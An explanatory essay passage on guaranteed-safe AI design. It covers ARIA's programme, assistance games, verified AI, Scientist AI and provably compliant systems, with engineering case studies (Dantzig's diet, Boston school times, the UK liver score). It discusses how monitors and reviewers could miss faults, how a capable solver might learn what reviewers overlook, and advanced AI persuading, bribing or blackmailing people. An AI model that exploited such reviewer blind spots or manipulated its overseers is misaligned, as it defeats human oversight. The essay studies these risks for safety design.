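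ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. It is still accepting proposals from more Blue Teams and reviews them every quarter. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

### What remains of the division

The revised thesis keeps most of the mathematical framework of 2024, including formal world models, specifications, certificates and a small trusted checker. Its automated systems may still combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup. The thesis also keeps a role for people. Ammann wants tools that help stakeholders state their goals and help reviewers find hidden assumptions, and she still funds research on whose preferences a specification should reflect. She argues that as AI takes over more of the proving, what people have to trust comes down to the specifications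 and the assumptions around them. This makes human reviewers more important than in 2024.

The revised thesis drops the division between human-level drafting models and a contained superhuman solver. Instead, "fleets of AI agents" would produce formal proofs, and teams of people and AI would write the world models and specifications together. The thesis sets no capability limit for either job and does not require the solver to be contained. An organisation could still choose to impose both, but under the 2026 plan the same frontier model could draft a firewall's specification and then prove that the firewall meets it.

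Using a stronger model makes proving no riskier, but it may well make drafting riskier. In the 2024 design, the approvers would be reading the work of a model no more capable than themselves, but now they may be reading the work of a much stronger one. On a related problem, Ammann writes that the programme assumes AI agents can help without anyone trusting them blindly, but that how much they can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. One of her open questions is whether to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

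The choice of cybersecurity reduces the need for one kind of human model, though ARIA's stated reasons for it are urgency and quick feedback. ARIA's call covers what it calls pure cyber, meaning attacks that consist of sending bits to a machine. An attacker wins by finding an input that makes the software behave in a way its designers did not intend. A proof that covers every possible input therefore does not require predicting what attackers will do, because their behaviour is treated as nondeterminism. The toy grid treats households in much the same way, except that somebody had to estimate how far they could move the frequency, while a computer's possible inputs follow from its design.

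This works only because the call leaves out attacks that go through people, such as phishing. ARIA puts pure cyber at 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so by that estimate 60% to 70% of the cost comes through channels these proofs don't cover, including deceived employees and compromised suppliers. Ammann also wants to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices when the tools are ready, and the world models for those will have to include the people who use them.

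## Other guaranteed-safe proposals and where they put the human model

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues grouped ARIA's programme with several other research agendas, including Stuart Russell's assistance games, Sanjit Seshia's verified AI, Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, and Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's provably compliant systems. All five researchers co-wrote the 2024 paper. All of these agendas aim for quantitative guarantees, but they put human models in very different places. In an assistance game, an estimate of what a person wants guides everything the AI does. Tegmark and Omohundro's simplest examples, such as a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials, need almost no model of people.

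### Assistance games

People often misstate their objectives. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) recall a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. They conclude that a machine should learn its purpose from the person it serves, instead of having developers give it a fixed one.

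They formalise this as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It consists of:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ, the possible values of a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants, and R, the reward that both players receive for a given state, pair of actions and θ.
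- P₀, the probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a random draw of the state and θ, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose an action and observe the other's choice. Both receive the same reward, and the robot has to work out θ from the human's actions.

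The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming they act optimally or nearly so. A robot that copied the reward function of someone who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself. In the game, the robot is instead rewarded when the human is. The human also has a reason to teach, because if she just makes coffee as efficiently as possible, the robot may not learn where the spare coffee is kept.

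The paper's example involves office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. It starts with every value of θ equally likely and assumes that she makes whatever is worth most to her at that moment. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, the robot infers only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own move but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

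Making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ), while teaching by making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. Teaching is therefore better when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.55). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same range in the game's optimal solution. A person who acted as inverse reinforcement learning assumes would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

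The robot in this game has both a representation of the human's preferences, which is its estimate of θ, and a predictor of her behaviour, which is an assumption about what a person with each value of θ would do. It uses the predictor to estimate θ from her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's update depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else, and not only on the action it observes. If the robot assumed that she makes two staples only when θ is below 1/3, its average estimate after seeing two staples would be 1/6 instead of 1/4.

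Any guarantee depends on that assumption. Suppose the human strongly prefers staples (θ = 0.1) but makes one of each because she wants to try out both machines. The robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, when 90 staples would have been worth 81. A proof that the robot chose the best action given its beliefs would still be correct. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers could verify, within such a game, that an AI is provably beneficial to the human, but that proof would also depend on the designers' assumptions about how the human behaves.

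Hadfield-Menell's team tested the effect of the assumption by having a simulated human steer a simulated robot around a grid, after which the robot had to act alone. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, demonstrators who taught the robot did better than those who collected as much reward as they could. The team also varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and an intermediate setting worked best. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that would lead to the same route. No real people took part, so the experiment shows that the assumption matters but not which assumption fits people.

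The mathematics includes two further simplifications. First, the optimal solution requires the players to coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, but the paper concedes that nobody can program a real person to follow an agreed policy. Second, θ never changes during the game, so a proof about the game could not cover a robot that changes what the person wants.

An assistant to a whole city would also have to learn from people who disagree. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, apply impossibility results from voting theory to this case and warn that people may act strategically. If the robot maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, someone with a mild preference has a reason to act as if it were strong. In the game they study, people first choose options for themselves, and then the robot chooses for everyone. They explore how far having to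 pick an option they like less discourages people from misleading the robot.

### Verified AI

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) use inverse reinforcement learning for a different purpose in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. They start from formal verification as chip designers practise it, where the verifier returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the result is no. In their main example, the property to check is that a self-driving car keeps a minimum distance from every other object while it moves.

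That property contains no human preferences, although somebody had to choose the distance. People appear in the environment model as the drivers of other cars, and when a car shares control with its own driver, the model includes that driver too. Seshia and colleagues therefore need a fairly detailed predictor of human behaviour. Engineers who verify simpler systems often let the environment do anything within set limits, as with the disturbances in the toy grid. In rush-hour traffic this would produce too many false alarms, because no controller could guarantee its distance if any car could swerve into any lane at any moment.

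One alternative is to learn drivers' goals from data and predict their actions from those goals. The paper warns that the quality of such a model is limited by the data and the features its designers chose. It calls for guarantees about the model's accuracy and for proofs that account for the remaining uncertainty.

In an assistance game, the learned reward function becomes the robot's goal, but in verified AI it only helps the car predict what other drivers will do. This makes errors easier to catch, because the car's sensors detect when a driver brakes harder than the model allows. Seshia's team wants designers to identify the assumptions about the environment that the proof depends on, and to choose ones the car can check as it drives. Ideally, the car could also explain to a human operator why it may be unable to keep its distance. A wrong estimate of θ is harder to notice, because the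 robot that makes 50 of each item observes nothing that contradicts its model unless the human objects.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, puts far more knowledge of people into his design and tries to remove the system's goals instead. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger comes from AI agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. They think training by reward tends to produce dangerous agents. They see a similar problem with training on human text, because a language model learns to continue text as people would, and people have goals and sometimes deceive one another.

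Their alternative has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the available data and assigns each theory a probability. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. They want scientists to use this system for research, and developers to use it as a guardrail on AI agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

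Much of the training data was written by people, who may be lying or mistaken. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat a statement as an observed event and its truth as a hidden cause that the system has to infer. If the data contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", they don't want the system to accept it as true just because somebody wrote it.

Suppose a supplier writes that its grid batteries respond within one second. Before reading this, the system gives the claim a 70% chance of being true. It estimates that the supplier would write the sentence 95% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, because the supplier wants the contract. A program that only predicts text would estimate the probability that the supplier writes the sentence, which is about 79%. After the system reads the sentence, its probability that the claim is true is about 85%. If only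 its model of the supplier changed, so that the supplier would write the sentence 5% of the time if it were false, that probability would be about 98%.

Scientist AI therefore needs a good model of people, including their motives for misleading others. Its designers accept this and argue that a system can model agents without being one. They try to prevent it from using its answers to influence people. The training objective has a single best solution, so a perfectly trained system could give only one probability for each question and could not choose an answer for its effects. The system can also make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence, so that an election forecast, for example, leaves out its own effect on voters.

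These measures have limits. A real network only approximates the best solution, and Bengio's team relies on more computing power to bring it closer. The team also acknowledges that a user could turn the system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and reporting the results of each step. That agent would have an excellent model of the people it dealt with, which Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to prevent by leaving out human models. The 2025 plan relies instead on security, law and technical guardrails to prevent this misuse.

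In the plan's short-term version, developers would make the first guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, which has already learned to imitate people. Only the long-term version, trained from scratch, would avoid this. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the approach.

The guardrail also needs an account of what counts as harm. Bengio's team thinks the difference between right and wrong can't be stated formally without listing every case, and allows questions in ordinary language. If an operator asked whether an action would cause serious harm, the system would probably have to interpret the phrase from its knowledge of how people use it. It would then represent people's preferences as well as predict their behaviour.

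### Provably compliant systems

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, plan for a hostile AI more capable than any person. They would let AI write both the software and the proof that the software meets its specification, because a short checker would reject a false proof, as in ARIA's design.

The design has several layers. *Proof-carrying code* is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. *Provably compliant hardware* might be a chip that runs only proof-carrying code. A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before a machine acts. A *provable meta-contract* controls how people can change the other contracts, for example through a fixed voting procedure.

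In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the chips would not run uncertified AI programs, DNA synthesisers would not operate without a proof of safety, and the drones would not fly. None of these checks requires predicting what terrorists will do. A proof that a molecule is safe does require a model of the human body, but that is not a human model in the sense used here.

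Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. They put models verified against the laws of physics at level 4, and learned theories of the kind Bengio proposes at level 2 unless they pass further checks. They expect that a single system could use very strict models of its sensors and weaker models of its dealings with people, because nobody can model social behaviour as rigorously.

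Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most powerful deployed software will not be neural networks. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI tools would then turn these into ordinary code. They propose this because the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify. The conversion could also leave out much of the general knowledge about people that a network learns in training, because a program that controls a power station, for example, doesn't need it.

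Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, which makes any small group in charge of something dangerous a target. Kumar and Garrabrant responded to the risk of manipulation by keeping models of people out of the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro would instead have secure hardware enforce precise conditions for each dangerous action, so that people have less to decide while the machine is running.

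This does not remove people from the system. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, but a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials. They also repeat a claim that for 15 years the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros. Even a sound proof that the missiles would launch only with the correct code would have given little protection against someone who guessed it.

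Their larger ambitions need more human modelling. They want networks of contracts that make people and companies bear the costs they impose on others, and designing these means predicting how people respond to incentives. They suggest that the highest meta-contract might encode basic human values, which would represent human preferences, and they leave open which principles can be stated precisely enough. They want people to write the specifications, with advanced AI helping to make sure that nothing desirable is missing. That AI would have to model what people want, like the elicitors in Dalrymple's 2022 plan, so a provably compliant system could run without a human model and still depend on one for its specification.

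## Objectives set by people and optimised by machines in control engineering and operations research

Engineers have long used algorithms that contain no model of people and rely on people to set their objectives. In control engineering, which keeps machines and power grids steady, and in operations research, which plans the use of scarce resources, a person writes down an objective and some constraints, and an algorithm finds the best solution to the problem as written. The algorithm has no information about people beyond what the formula contains. People have often written the wrong formula and taken anywhere from a few minutes to several years to notice.

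### The regulator and its two weights

A basic example is the linear-quadratic regulator. The engineer Rudolf Kalman published the general theory in 1960, the same year as the filter that bears his name, according to the historical paper *Kalman 1960*. Let x again be the gap between the grid's frequency and 50 hertz, and suppose that the controller directly sets the speed u at which the gap changes, so that dx/dt = u. A large gap is bad, but so is a violent correction, which wears out machinery. The engineer gives each a weight, q and r, and looks for the controller with the lowest total cost over all future time:

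J = ∫ (q x² + r u²) dt.

Suppose the correction is proportional to the gap, so that u = −kx, where k is called the gain. A gap that starts at x₀ then shrinks as x₀e^(−kt), and the cost is

J = (x₀²/2)(q/k + rk).

A higher gain lowers the first term, which measures the gap, and raises the second, which measures the effort. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at k = √(q/r).

No other kind of controller does better than u = −kx. If rk² = q, the cost at each moment equals r(u + kx)² minus the rate of change of rkx². Over the whole run, the second term adds up to rkx₀² whatever the controller does. The cost is therefore lowest when the first term is always zero, which means u = −kx.

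If q/r is 1, the gain is 1 and the gap falls to 37% of its starting size in one second. Raising q/r to 100 raises the gain to 10, and the gap falls to 37% in a tenth of a second. But the first correction and the total effort, measured as the integral of u², are both ten times as large.

People affect this calculation only through the engineer's choice of q and r. A common rule of thumb sets each weight to one over the square of the largest value she would accept. If she would accept a gap of 0.5 hertz and a correction of 0.05 hertz per second, q is 4, r is 400 and the gain is 0.1, roughly that of the toy grid's controller that removed a tenth of the gap each second. She simulates the result and adjusts the weights if she dislikes the response. Her knowledge of customers' patience and the owners' budget affects the controller only through the ratio of q to r.

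Unlike a guaranteed-safe controller, the regulator has no hard limit in its cost function. A big enough disturbance will push the gap past 0.5 hertz even though the regulator is still optimal. The engineer has to check the limit separately, as with the certificate for the toy grid.

### Kalman's inverse question

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman reversed the usual problem by asking for all the objectives that make a given controller optimal. He answered this for linear systems with a single control and quadratic costs.

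For the regulator above, a gain of 0.1 is optimal exactly when r is 100 times q. Someone who found the controller without its documentation could recover this ratio but not the engineer's reason for choosing it, which might have been to protect old turbines or to save money on batteries.

Some controllers that work are optimal for no such objective. Take a cart that has to stop at a mark, where x is its distance from the mark, v its speed and u its acceleration. The rule u = −x − v brings the cart to rest at the mark after some overshooting. If the objective puts weight a on x², b on v² and 1 on u², the best rule is

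u = −√a · x − √(b + 2√a) · v.

Matching the cart's rule requires a = 1 and b = −1. The negative weight b would reward the cart for moving fast, so no objective that penalises distance, speed and effort produces this behaviour.

Finding the objective that a given controller optimises can help people check the controller, because it expresses the design as a trade-off. A gain of 10 implies an objective in which a gap of 0.1 hertz is as bad as a correction of 1 hertz per second. An engineer may have an opinion about that trade-off even if she has none about the number 10.

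Later researchers asked the same question about people steering machines by hand, assuming that they too were minimising some cost. An algorithm that infers q and r from a person's steering contains a human model, because it estimates her preferences. When an engineer chooses q and r herself, her preferences stay outside the algorithm. Inverse reinforcement learning, which assistance games build on, makes the same kind of inference. As the cart example shows, this inference can fail because a person's behaviour may fit no objective of the assumed form.

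### Dantzig's diet

George Dantzig, an American mathematician, invented the simplex method in 1947 to solve *linear programs*, problems in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, describes its first large test. During the war, the US Army had wanted a cheap diet that would meet a soldier's nutritional needs, and the economist George Stigler had worked on the same problem. If x_j is the amount of food j, c_j its price, a_ij the amount of nutrient i in it and b_i the amount of that nutrient a person needs, the task is to

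minimise Σ c_j x_j, subject to Σ a_ij x_j ≥ b_i for every nutrient i, with no x_j below zero.

Stigler's data covered 77 foods, and the program had nine equations. In the autumn of 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent a total of about 120 working days solving it. The solution was a diet costing $39.69 a year at 1939 prices. Stigler had already found one costing $39.93 using a clever shortcut.

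The solution comes with a certificate of the kind that guaranteed-safe AI relies on. Suppose each nutrient is given a price such that the nutrients in any food are worth no more than the food costs. Any adequate diet must then cost at least as much as the required nutrients are worth at those prices. If that figure is also $39.69, no cheaper adequate diet exists. Checking this takes one sum of nine products for each food, or about 700 multiplications, and does not require trusting the clerks.

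That doesn't mean anyone should eat the diet. Stigler wrote, "No one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." Garille and Gass (2001) call the diet problem a prime example of a model that describes the real situation faithfully but whose solution has a validity "close to zero".

In the early 1950s, when Dantzig worked at the RAND Corporation, his doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. He fed data on more than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701 and limited himself to fewer than 1,500 calories a day. Reasoning that dieters are always hungry, he replaced the objective with maximising the feeling of being full, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it. His wife, Anne, was to cook whatever the program chose.

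- **First menu:** a slightly odd but conceivable dinner, plus 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so every gallon counted as filling. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food.
- **Second menu:** 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit out the brine. His doctor told him that the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a limit of three cubes, and by his account this was the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.
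- **Third menu:** two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that he would make it to the hospital, and he put a limit on bran.
- **Fourth menu:** almost the same, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran.

In Dantzig's own account, the program never produced a menu that he and Anne accepted, although people often say that adding the missing constraints fixed the menus. Anne got tired of the game and put him on her own diet, using the good ideas from the menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

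The vinegar came from a false entry in the data, which in a guaranteed-safe system would be an error in the world model. The bouillon, bran and molasses came from limits that nobody had written down, which would be gaps in the specification. Both faults also depended on using dry weight to measure how full someone feels, though the two are only loosely related. Correcting the false entry did not supply the missing limits, and once bran was limited, molasses became the next best choice because it has similar nutrients.

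### Boston's school start times

Dantzig wrote the objective for his own diet, judged the results and would have had to follow them. In public programmes, different people usually fill these roles. *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, describes one such case. In 2017, Boston's school district held a competition to redesign its bus system, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. The team's program also set each school's start time. The district wanted later starts for teenagers, younger children home before dark, support for pupils with special needs, lower costs, and a fairer distribution of good start times between racial groups. The program took about thirty minutes to choose from roughly 10¹²⁰ possibilities.

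By those measures the plan was a success. Under the old timetable, the most desirable start, between 8 and 9 a.m., was the most common slot only for white pupils, and just 39% of them had it. Under the new one, about 54% of pupils in each major racial group would have had it.

But the plan would have changed 84% of start times, moving some younger children from 9:30 to 7:15. The School Committee approved the policy on 6 December 2017, according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). Parents collected more than 8,000 signatures against it, and about 80 people testified at a crowded meeting. On 22 December the district withdrew the plan, which its superintendent said had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules" than officials intended, according to the Associated Press (2017). The proposal had not accounted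 for whether parents could get to work on time and manage several children's timetables at once, according to MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools*.

During its consultation, the district held 17 meetings and reached about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff. According to Goodman, though, the consultation did not make clear how the new times would change pupils' days, and families had no chance to try out the model. They were asked about goals but saw what those goals meant for their own children only when the schedule came out.

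Joichi Ito, an MIT professor, attributed the revolt to a misunderstanding, and thought that people who understood what the algorithm was optimising would have agreed that the new schedule was better overall. Goodman allows that the change may have been unacceptable to too many families however officials explained it. The position of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a lawyers' civil rights committee supports her view. They opposed the plan, which was meant to benefit minority families, because poorer households had less flexibility to adjust to it. The fault seems to lie more in the objective than in people's understanding of it, because the objective counted a good start time as a benefit but did not count the difficulty of changing to it.

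Goodman notes that the team could have run the program again with more weight on stability, with some loss of equity. This is the regulator's trade-off between q and r, with disruption to families' routines in place of wear on machinery. Nobody asked the team to do it, and the district gave up savings of up to $15 million. The district did adopt the new bus routing, which eliminated nearly 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, probably because families care much less about which streets a bus takes than about when it comes.

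### The liver score

In the UK, the dispute over liver transplants has been about the objective itself. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced a national scheme for offering livers donated after brain death. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as more years of life from each transplanted liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list. For most patients, a formula with 28 variables predicts how long they would live with the liver on offer and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score. The optimisation then only has to sort patients by score, and the liver is offered first to the patient with the highest.

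The predictions stop at five years because the developers had no readily available data on longer survival. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the formula predicts about 4.5 years with a new liver for almost everyone. The score therefore mostly measures how soon a patient would die without one. Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, so they rank lower, although many of them would gain more from one over a whole lifetime.

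Among patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh, the formula predicts that those aged 60 or over would typically live 263 days without a transplant, compared with 861 days for those aged 25 to 49. With a transplant, the predictions are almost equal, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. The older group's median score is 1,317 and the younger group's is 706, although the two groups are equally ill by standard measures.

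In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group had warned that a five-year cap would understate the benefit to younger patients. In 2023 the *Financial Times* quoted a liver specialist who said that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that in three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, and another 285 by other routes. The figures disprove the specialist's claim as stated, but patients who receive livers through the score can still rank lower than they would without the cap.

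A separate fault affected patients with liver cancer. The developers had fitted one set of equations to these patients and another to patients without liver cancer, using different data. As a result, changing a patient's record from no cancer to cancer could raise the predicted survival without a transplant and so lower the score. For about the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. Each set of equations looked reasonable by itself, and the fault showed up only when someone compared their predictions for the same patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* dates the revised estimates to October 2022, four and a half years after the launch.

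Waiting-list deaths fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, but the longer-term results are more mixed. According to the ninety-month review, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the scheme. Since then, the share has been between 6% and 12%, depending on the year. Narayanan's team also notes that the move from regional to national sharing happened at the same time as the new score and may explain part of any improvement.

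Seven patient organisations accept that fewer people die waiting, but they still dispute the objective. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response to an official review of the scheme, they ask for the weighting of age to be reviewed and for quality of life to count. One patient waited more than three years and by the second could do little but nap on the sofa, yet the score counts a year like that as a full year of survival. Adding quality of life would also be disputed, because its effect on patients' ranking depends on how it is counted. Counting poor quality of life on the waiting list would move such patients up, while counting the quality of the years gained, as some health systems do, can move disabled people down.

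According to PSC Support's *Response to the NLOS Review*, the official review recommended that the revised scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable. In late 2025, ten years after the first warning, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) was still evaluating what to change.

Hand-written rules cause disputes too. The same body used to place children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and children waited five times as long. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that it changed the rule in December 2026 after pressure from doctors and families. Anyone could read that rule, but spotting the age effect in the liver score required a calculation. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, learned of the score by accident and understood how it treated her only after she found a web app that calculates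 it, built by a surgeon and his team.

### What changes with a far stronger solver

With any solver, people can run the algorithm, look at the output and correct the objective. Inside a formal world model, each attempt takes little effort and has no real-world consequences. Tools like Meredith's web app also remain useful, because people can ask what a specification implies for them without understanding how the solver works. The elicitors in Dalrymple's 2022 plan search for outcomes that satisfy the stated preferences but that people would hate. They would do some of the checking that Anne Dantzig did on the menus, before a person had to review any output.

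Her job was easy because the menus were obviously wrong. The simplex method had no information about what people find plausible, so it couldn't favour menus that merely looked sensible. Her judgement was the kind of independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant want to protect. The missing information also caused the absurd menus, because the salt limit was common sense and nobody had written it down. A solver built from a pretrained frontier model, as in ARIA's 2024 design, would start with the information that people don't drink vinegar by the gallon. It would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a reader would be less likely to spot the ones that remained.

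Keeping human models out of the solver does not guarantee that people will see its faults. The liver formula contains no model of the officials who approved it, yet its faults went uncorrected for years because they were shifts in rank among thousands of patients. Faults in the output of a very capable solver, such as a controller for a whole grid, would also be harder to see than faults in a dinner menu.

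Dantzig's mistakes also did little harm, since a bad menu led only to a mouthful of brine. Boston had about nine months between the vote and the first day of the new timetable, and it reversed its decision after 16 days. A grid controller that sends an order every second leaves people no such time to correct a mistake. The monitor that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would not catch a missing preference, because a grid that cut off the same town every evening could still match its world model's predictions exactly.

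A stronger solver is also better at finding gaps in the constraints. Dantzig's program moved from bran to molasses within a day, with only a few hundred foods to choose from. The satisfiable specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues insist on would only partly help. A solver that only had to find an adequate menu under 1,500 calories would not favour 200 bouillon cubes, but it would not rule them out either, and a menu that included them would pass the check.

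## What a solver can know about people when it works only on formal models

Dantzig's program had no information about eaters beyond the figures and limits he had typed in. The claim that a guaranteed-safe solver works only on formal models is weaker, because it restricts the solver's inputs and outputs but not what the solver has already learned in training. While it searches, the solver receives only formal objects, namely a world model, a specification, the set of starting conditions to cover and the checker's replies. It releases only a policy and a certificate, which the checker reads before any person does.

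Kumar and Garrabrant express their worry about audits as *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. When a system models people, its outputs share more information with the human judgement that will audit them. The same measure shows how information about people can reach a solver. Let H be the way the reviewers judge, including what convinces them and what they overlook. Let W be the solver's weights (the numbers that training sets in a neural network), X the files it receives and O its output. If H can affect the output only through the weights and the files, a standard result called the data-processing inequality gives

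I(O; H) ≤ I(W, X; H).

The output cannot contain more information about the reviewers than the weights and files do together. The weights and files already account for the solver's objective, because training for an objective shapes the weights and the specification is one of the files. If people reject some results and keep others, the result they keep can contain further information about the reviewers, because it then depends directly on H.

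### Weights

In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple builds the solver from a pretrained frontier model, so it inherits that model's knowledge of people. For the proof search, he would adapt the model to use *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Further training on proofs would add skills and probably remove little of what the model knows about people. Dalrymple wanted certificates so that "black-box" AI could do the hard searching without reducing confidence in the proofs, and he was not trying to remove this knowledge.

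In the paper that named the field, Dalrymple and colleagues describe an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and may only add to a library of formal facts. It is trained only on mathematics and computer science, so it never learns to communicate with people about anything else and has no significant knowledge of the outside world. They think this limits its potential to seek power, and that AI of this kind could do much of the specialised verification work at a near-expert level without raising significant safety concerns.

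Their sketch of how to train an expert-level reasoning system is less strict. Language models would index all the literature of mathematics and computer science, extract the definitions and theorems, and translate them into a formal language. A prover would try to prove the translations, and its successes would train both the translator and the prover. If developers made either one by adapting a general language model, it would inherit that model's knowledge of people. Computer science also includes research on phishing, persuasive design and the warnings that users ignore, so an agent trained on all of it would learn a good deal about human mistakes. Developers could leave those fields out, since a solver for grid controllers would hardly need them.

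The best evidence that such a narrow solver could compete is AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes its training. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes the next step in a proof and estimates how promising the position is. Its developers pretrained it on 300 billion tokens (fragments of text), then on 300,000 examples of an unfinished proof paired with a next step. It then practised on 80 million problems that software had translated into formal language. In this last and largest stage, a proof checker judged the network's proofs instead of a human. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest in the competition.

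AlphaProof relied partly on a general model, because a version of Google's Gemini did the translating. ABEL, another system that *AI for Mathematics* covers, needed far less formal data. It used only 244 formal statements in its reinforcement learning stage and performed about as well as the best provers of its time. Other developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, have started from general models. DeepSeek built the largest version of its 2025 prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, on DeepSeek-V3, a general language model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as AlphaProof's 300 billion.

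An olympiad medal does not show that a narrow prover could certify a grid controller, because olympiad problems are short and self-contained. A grid is a far larger problem, and the solver has to find the controller as well as the proof. General models are improving at long engineering tasks. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

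Money may be a bigger obstacle than ability for a solver trained only on mathematics. When ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award in 2025, it gave up investing in specialised AI systems that could use its tools. Dalrymple hoped that frontier AI companies would train their next models on those tools, which ARIA would release as open source. If they do, general models will get better at proving things, and fewer organisations will have a reason to pay for a separate solver. Such a solver would need a buyer willing to pay extra for a system with no knowledge of people.

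### Inputs

Even a solver trained only on mathematics receives information about people if engineers put a demand forecast into the world model. They include that information on purpose and can see what it is, but the files can also carry information that nobody meant to send.

Dalrymple's thesis discusses specifications that contain a condition called "Injured". Because a proof does not depend on what its terms are called, engineers could rename the condition "p17" before giving the file to the solver, and any certificate it found would still be valid after they restored the name. A solver trained only on mathematics would learn little from either name, but a frontier model would associate "Injured" with what its training text said about accidents, lawsuits and public inquiries.

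Renaming would not hide everything, because a demand curve that peaks on weekday evenings and changes shape every 25 December is recognisable without labels. *Thoughts on Human Models* notes that even abstract tasks reveal something about the people who set them, especially when the tasks stand in for human problems, as a grid specification does. If the solver is a frontier model, it only needs to learn from the files which country and regulator are involved, and it can draw on its training for the rest.

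The history of the files reveals more about people than the files do. In the 2024 thesis, drafting models discuss parts of the world model with people in threads, much as programmers do in code review. Ammann's 2026 design is a database that keeps abandoned branches and dead ends as well as successful paths, and gives each AI agent its own copy to read and write. These records would help engineers learn why someone chose a limit. They would also show a solver which drafts reviewers sent back and which faults they missed.

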